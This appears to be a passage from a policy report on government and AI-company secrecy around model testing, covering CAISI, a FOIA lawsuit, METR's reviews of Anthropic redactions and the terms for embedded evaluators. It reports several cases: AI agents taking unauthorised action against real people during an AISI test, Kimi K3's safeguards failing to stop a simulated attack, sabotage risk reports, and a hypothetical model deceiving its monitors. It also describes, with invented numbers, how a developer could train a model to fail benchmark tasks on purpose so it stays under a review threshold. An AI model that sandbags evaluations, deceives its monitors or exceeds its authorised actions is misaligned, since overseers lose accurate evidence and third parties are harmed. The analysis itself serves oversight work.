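The restriction on sharing, if there is one, could make American models less safe by keeping them from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests them and has a public record of finding problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI in their own documents with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The same documents credit CAISI with none. This doesn't prove that CAISI's testing was worse, because it may have found flaws that the companies could not mention.

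### The lawsuit over the records

The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies and White House offices on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's view that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

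The government responded quickly at first and had released 132 pages of records by mid-September. Protect Democracy shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Marcus was surprised by the speed but thought the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the terms for companies to join a new clearinghouse for software flaws called GOLD EAGLE, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. Despite an agreement in September, the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

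The refusal came on 30 October, 12 weeks after the original request. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out what they were:

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
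| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

"Privilege" here covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

The government argued in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It did not make that argument about the draft executive order, the record it offered on the framework's legal authority. The public therefore cannot see the legal reasoning behind the system, even though the government does not claim that releasing it would help an enemy.

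The government said it had derived the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, so some of the secrecy protects the companies' business as well as the country. The index of records included nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### The case for a secret benchmark

The administration has given only brief reasons for the secrecy. The letter cited national security, and the *Journal* reported that officials were worried about models helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A stronger argument for secrecy is based on how hacking tests work.

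A realistic test might include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or techniques that the NSA uses itself. Publishing either would help attackers directly.

Publishing the tasks would also make the test easier to cheat. Some developers would prefer a low score, because a high one could lead to a government review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and a new model can solve 60. A developer that knew the tasks could train the model to fail 11 of them. The model would then score 49 and avoid review, but would be almost as dangerous in a real attack. If the tasks were secret, the developer would have to make the model worse at hacking in general, which would reduce the danger.

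Test results can be sensitive too. If officials published a finding that a particular model could break into a common type of hospital computer, criminals would learn which model to steal and which targets to try. Officials could reasonably withhold that finding until hospitals had installed a fix.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face probing questions about their models' architecture, their training data and the results of attempts to break their safeguards. An answer about training could easily reveal something like the honesty method, and a company would be unlikely to volunteer that answer if it might appear in a public report.

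These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret and delay some of the results, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified. It suggests that officials keep their attack tests secret but publish a threshold, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether they face a review. The state laws already use a public threshold like this. A developer could still aim to stay just below the threshold, but officials could move it as models changed.

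### Objections from both parties

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the halt on competitive grounds. In a letter of 30 June, published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported a role for the NSA and warned about theft by foreign adversaries, but wanted the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American companies and independent testers, and that reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

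Budd's argument is a useful reply to people who assume that competing with China always favours secrecy. It is strongest for tests of Chinese models, because publishing the results exposes a rival's weaknesses without revealing American methods. It is less convincing for tests of the newest American models, because detailed results might help an attacker.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, raised a similar complaint. On 13 August he wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to evaluate Chinese models for both and publish the results where appropriate. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies.

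Think tanks on the left and right both concluded that the voluntary scheme had become closer to compulsory licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), citing the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, criticised the system for deciding which models to approve as opaque and "almost vibes-based".

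They object mainly to the government's power over releases, but secrecy makes that power harder to check. If officials approved one company's model in a week and held a competitor's for a month, outsiders could not compare the two cases against the rules.

Secrecy could be especially hard on newcomers. A small developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell in advance whether its model is covered. It could ask the government, but it may lack the testing agreements and regular contact with officials that large developers already have. When a start-up builds security tools on other companies' models, a larger competitor that is a trusted partner gets the newest model first, and the start-up cannot look up how to qualify. The public record does not show how often either problem has occurred, so this objection rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

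Some of the critics also have a stake in the dispute. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, filed a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit.

The framework also does little about Chinese developers. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about. The uncertainty therefore mostly burdens American developers.

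### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI still published some of its work. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, one week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before anyone could download its weights.

K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting this. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how well models can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never achieved the most serious step, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

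Seven weeks after the order, officials published a detailed report on hacking, the subject of the classified benchmark. They could do so because a public test was enough to produce useful results. The report averaged the results of the best American models, so readers learned how far ahead those models were without seeing detailed results for any one of them.

The assessment did not cover censorship, which CAISI had measured in Kimi K2 Thinking. This omission fits Khanna's complaint, but the two institutes described the work as a preliminary study of cyber capabilities and may never have meant to cover censorship.

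CAISI also still publishes methods. On 24 November, under its new name CAISSI, it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

CAISI appears to have published no report devoted to a new American model since June. Officials have continued to release general advice on testing and evidence of a Chinese model's weaknesses, while keeping results for American models inside the government. This pattern could reflect worry about the American lead or a wish to spare American companies embarrassment, and the published reports cannot show which motive mattered more.

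### Who controls the testers

By November, CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

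The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director has run the centre since.

The White House cyber office has also changed leaders. Sean Cairncross left his post as national cyber director in November (Otto, 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*). Days later, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took on the job temporarily (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). The country's intelligence chief therefore now leads the office that refused to release the framework.

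None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding. But a company that sent the honesty method to the government could not be sure who would control it a few months later. If an official suppressed an inconvenient test result, outsiders would have no published report to compare with the company's claims.

### How far the secrecy spread

The executive order classified the benchmarking process. Within five months, officials had also withheld the rules for using it, the names of the trusted partners, the record of its legal authority and most test results. Some of this may be justified, but the order did not require it.

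A law that created a classified channel for safety findings would therefore need to specify what stays public. It could require officials to publish the rules for submitting findings, how many findings they received, how many they passed to other developers, and when each restriction would expire, none of which would reveal to China how a method worked.

Britain's experience suggests that a government can test dangerous abilities and still disclose a good deal. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. In 10 of the test's 122 runs, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published its *Incident Report* and a full technical report a week later, on 4 August, while also working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This was only one incident, and AISI chose to disclose it.

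Because the testing is classified, the public cannot tell how well the American system has worked. The NSA's benchmark may have exposed a dangerous ability that a developer then fixed before release. The tests may also have missed something important, or a foreign intelligence service may have already copied the results undetected. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

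There is also no public evidence that any company has used the new system to share alignment research, or that officials have passed one company's safety method to another. The events of 2026 show a lot about how the government handles its own test results, but not whether a classified channel would get something like the honesty method to the engineers who could use it.

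## Whether national security claims shield developers from accountability

Developers also cite national security and rivalry with China as reasons not to publish, and critics accuse them of doing so to avoid rules, hide embarrassing findings and keep evidence from courts. A company's motives are hard to prove because it can sincerely worry about China and still benefit from secrecy. It is easier to check whether anyone outside the company could have caught a false security claim.

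### What OpenAI told lawmakers

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. That August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, opposing it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies had the expertise to manage risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and weaken America's lead in AI.

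Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the protocols, if not to the protocols themselves. He preferred federal action and endorsed three bills in Congress. As he described them, they would have supported a government testing institute, access to research computing and training for workers, but would not have placed a safety duty on OpenAI.

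Some people with security experience disagreed with Kwon. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from the senator's office, lists Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, among the bill's supporters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

OpenAI relied more heavily on arguments about China in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI action plan. Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, argued that China could benefit from American state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would tell the federal government about risks and new capabilities, and the government would strongly protect whatever they shared. In return, participating companies would get relief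 from the 781 AI bills already introduced in the states that year, as well as protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

Lehane made a similar argument about copyright, saying that Chinese developers probably had the same data already and would ignore the law. Meyer (2025) reported both requests in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged senators to require licences for the most powerful models.

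Like OpenAI, Google wanted federal policy to override state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. Just Security found that this was a common theme in submissions from companies, universities and other organisations.

Lehane was right about enforcement, since a California court can fine OpenAI much more easily than DeepSeek. But OpenAI argued against state laws without estimating how much they would reduce the American lead, so legislators could not compare that loss with the benefit of safer models. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and the American lead still seems to have grown by the end of the year. This is weak evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had, because SB 53 is a lighter law and American chip restrictions were slowing Chinese developers.

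OpenAI consistently preferred federal to state law. In 2025 it wanted the federal scheme to be voluntary, but by 2026 it wanted binding rules, as its June blueprint and September appeal to Congress show. It may have changed its mind because its models had become more dangerous, or because a federal law had become the best way to stop the states from going further.

None of these requests concerned publishing research. They are a reason to ask for evidence when a developer cites China, but they do not show that a particular finding is safe to publish.

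### What Anthropic has redacted

Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They do not need an official's approval before redacting. The attorney general might examine the unredacted version during an investigation, but would need a reason to start one.

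An outside assessor who reads both versions can provide an earlier check, as METR has done for Anthropic. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free access to models.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were right, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redacted material included how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. METR judged the redactions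 justified on balance. It also recommended summarising some of the evidence about how much more capable the new models might be, and Anthropic added information on this to the public version.

A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, four of which Anthropic attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found these labels mostly fair. METR considered one of the four passages commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

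These reviews left a gap because METR did not judge whether Anthropic's report should have included other information that the company had shared with METR only privately. The same limit applies to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A company can therefore avoid a visible redaction by leaving an awkward fact out of the document.

Careful wording can also hide uncertainty. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied a factor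 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of its doubt, and this came to light because an outsider had read both versions.

### The terms that outside assessors accept

METR asked AI companies questions for a pilot Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, and the companies could redact their answers. METR used OpenAI's updated answers when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about that evaluation. A company with this right can block an unwelcome finding without citing security concerns.

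Anthropic accepted weaker control in October, when it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR has the right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under roughly these terms.

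In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) covers them in more detail. Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

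| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can withhold | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
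| What the assessor can tell the public | Whether the company redacted anything and whether that mattered | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo has the clearest protection against a company hiding unfavourable conclusions, though OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind them. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public that it declined.

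The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because it applies regardless of what Transluce finds. If Transluce found that one of those models deceived its monitors, OpenAI could keep the finding from the public without explaining how it would benefit a rival. The finding would still reach a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's full report. The committee could press the company to act, but outside researchers could not check the result.

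Limits on access can matter as much as redactions, because assessors cannot report what they do not see. In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

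Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay protects the public in cases like the weapons passage.

### The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

In October 1948 an American B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen people on board died. The widows of three civilians sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, citing national security. The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the report in private, and ruled for the widows when the government refused.

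The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that judges must decide whether a claim of secrecy is reasonable, but should not automatically insist on reading the document, even in private. The court noted that the widows could question the surviving crew instead. The widows later settled for about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the civilians killed found it. The report described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own maintenance orders required, but gave no technical details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court, alleging fraud. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, accepting that the Air Force might have meant to protect information about the bomber itself.

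The claim may therefore have been honest. But the report was much more embarrassing than sensitive, and the Supreme Court accepted the claim even though no judge had read the report.

Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege. If someone sued an AI company over an accident, the company would have to persuade officials to claim it, which they might do if the evidence included a classified test of the model. So far, the accusation that developers use national security to keep evidence from courts is mostly a warning about what could happen in such a lawsuit. A company can ask a judge to protect its trade secrets, but the judge and, in most cases, the other side's lawyers can still read them.

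### Sound claims and voluntary disclosures

Some developers' claims are well founded. Chinese companies have worked hard to copy American models, and a training recipe like the honesty method would help them. The best evidence that companies can redact responsibly is METR's reviews of the two sabotage reports, because METR had read what Anthropic removed and mostly agreed with its decisions.

Companies have also volunteered bad news. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that the company had disclosed the incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. OpenAI had a reason to look candid because the break-in at Hugging Face had already attracted wide attention, but disclosing six more incidents could have damaged its reputation further. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for revealing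 alarming information in August that it did not have to disclose, provided that it was not silently omitting the worst.

### Four tests for a security claim

A sound national security claim identifies specific information and explains how a rival could use it. "This recipe would let a Chinese developer build more reliable agents" is specific enough to examine, whereas "We are in a race with China" could justify withholding anything.

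The company should also guard the same information elsewhere. If it showed the honesty method to customers or let staff describe it at conferences, it could hardly claim that publishing the method would endanger the country.

An independent reviewer should be able to check a national security claim against the full material and disagree publicly. No such reviewer checked the Air Force's claim in *Reynolds*.

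Finally, the restriction should expire unless the company can justify it again. The weapons passage might need three months of secrecy. The honesty method might need longer, but its value to a rival would fall as other developers found similar methods.

A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true, because a company sometimes cannot be specific without revealing the secret. But each failure is a reason to demand more evidence before accepting the claim.

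### Applying the tests to Anthropic's November redactions

In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic's explanation is not very specific, since a single sentence covers most of the key evidence. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Anthropic's explanation does not mention China or national security. It applies as much to OpenAI and Google as to DeepSeek, so it is a claim about the pace of AI development and perhaps about commercial advantage. A law that allowed redactions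 only for national security might not allow these, but SB 53's trade secret exception probably would.

Anthropic seems to guard this kind of information consistently. It redacted details of its training and internal research from the 2025 sabotage report, and in its October announcement it gave training and computing power as examples of what it will not publish.

The redactions also had a fairly good independent check, since METR saw the evidence and Anthropic could not stop it from telling readers how much was missing. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they cannot see it. NPR reports that the assessment has already led some people in the field to call for new regulation, and legislators would have to decide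 how to respond without most of the best evidence.

The weakest point is that METR's summary of the redactions gives no date on which the evidence will become public. Details of how Anthropic did its research in October 2026 would help a competitor now but probably much less in a year, because methods are changing quickly. Anthropic could set a date by which it will either publish each item or explain why it still needs protection, and let congressional staff read the full assessment in private until then.
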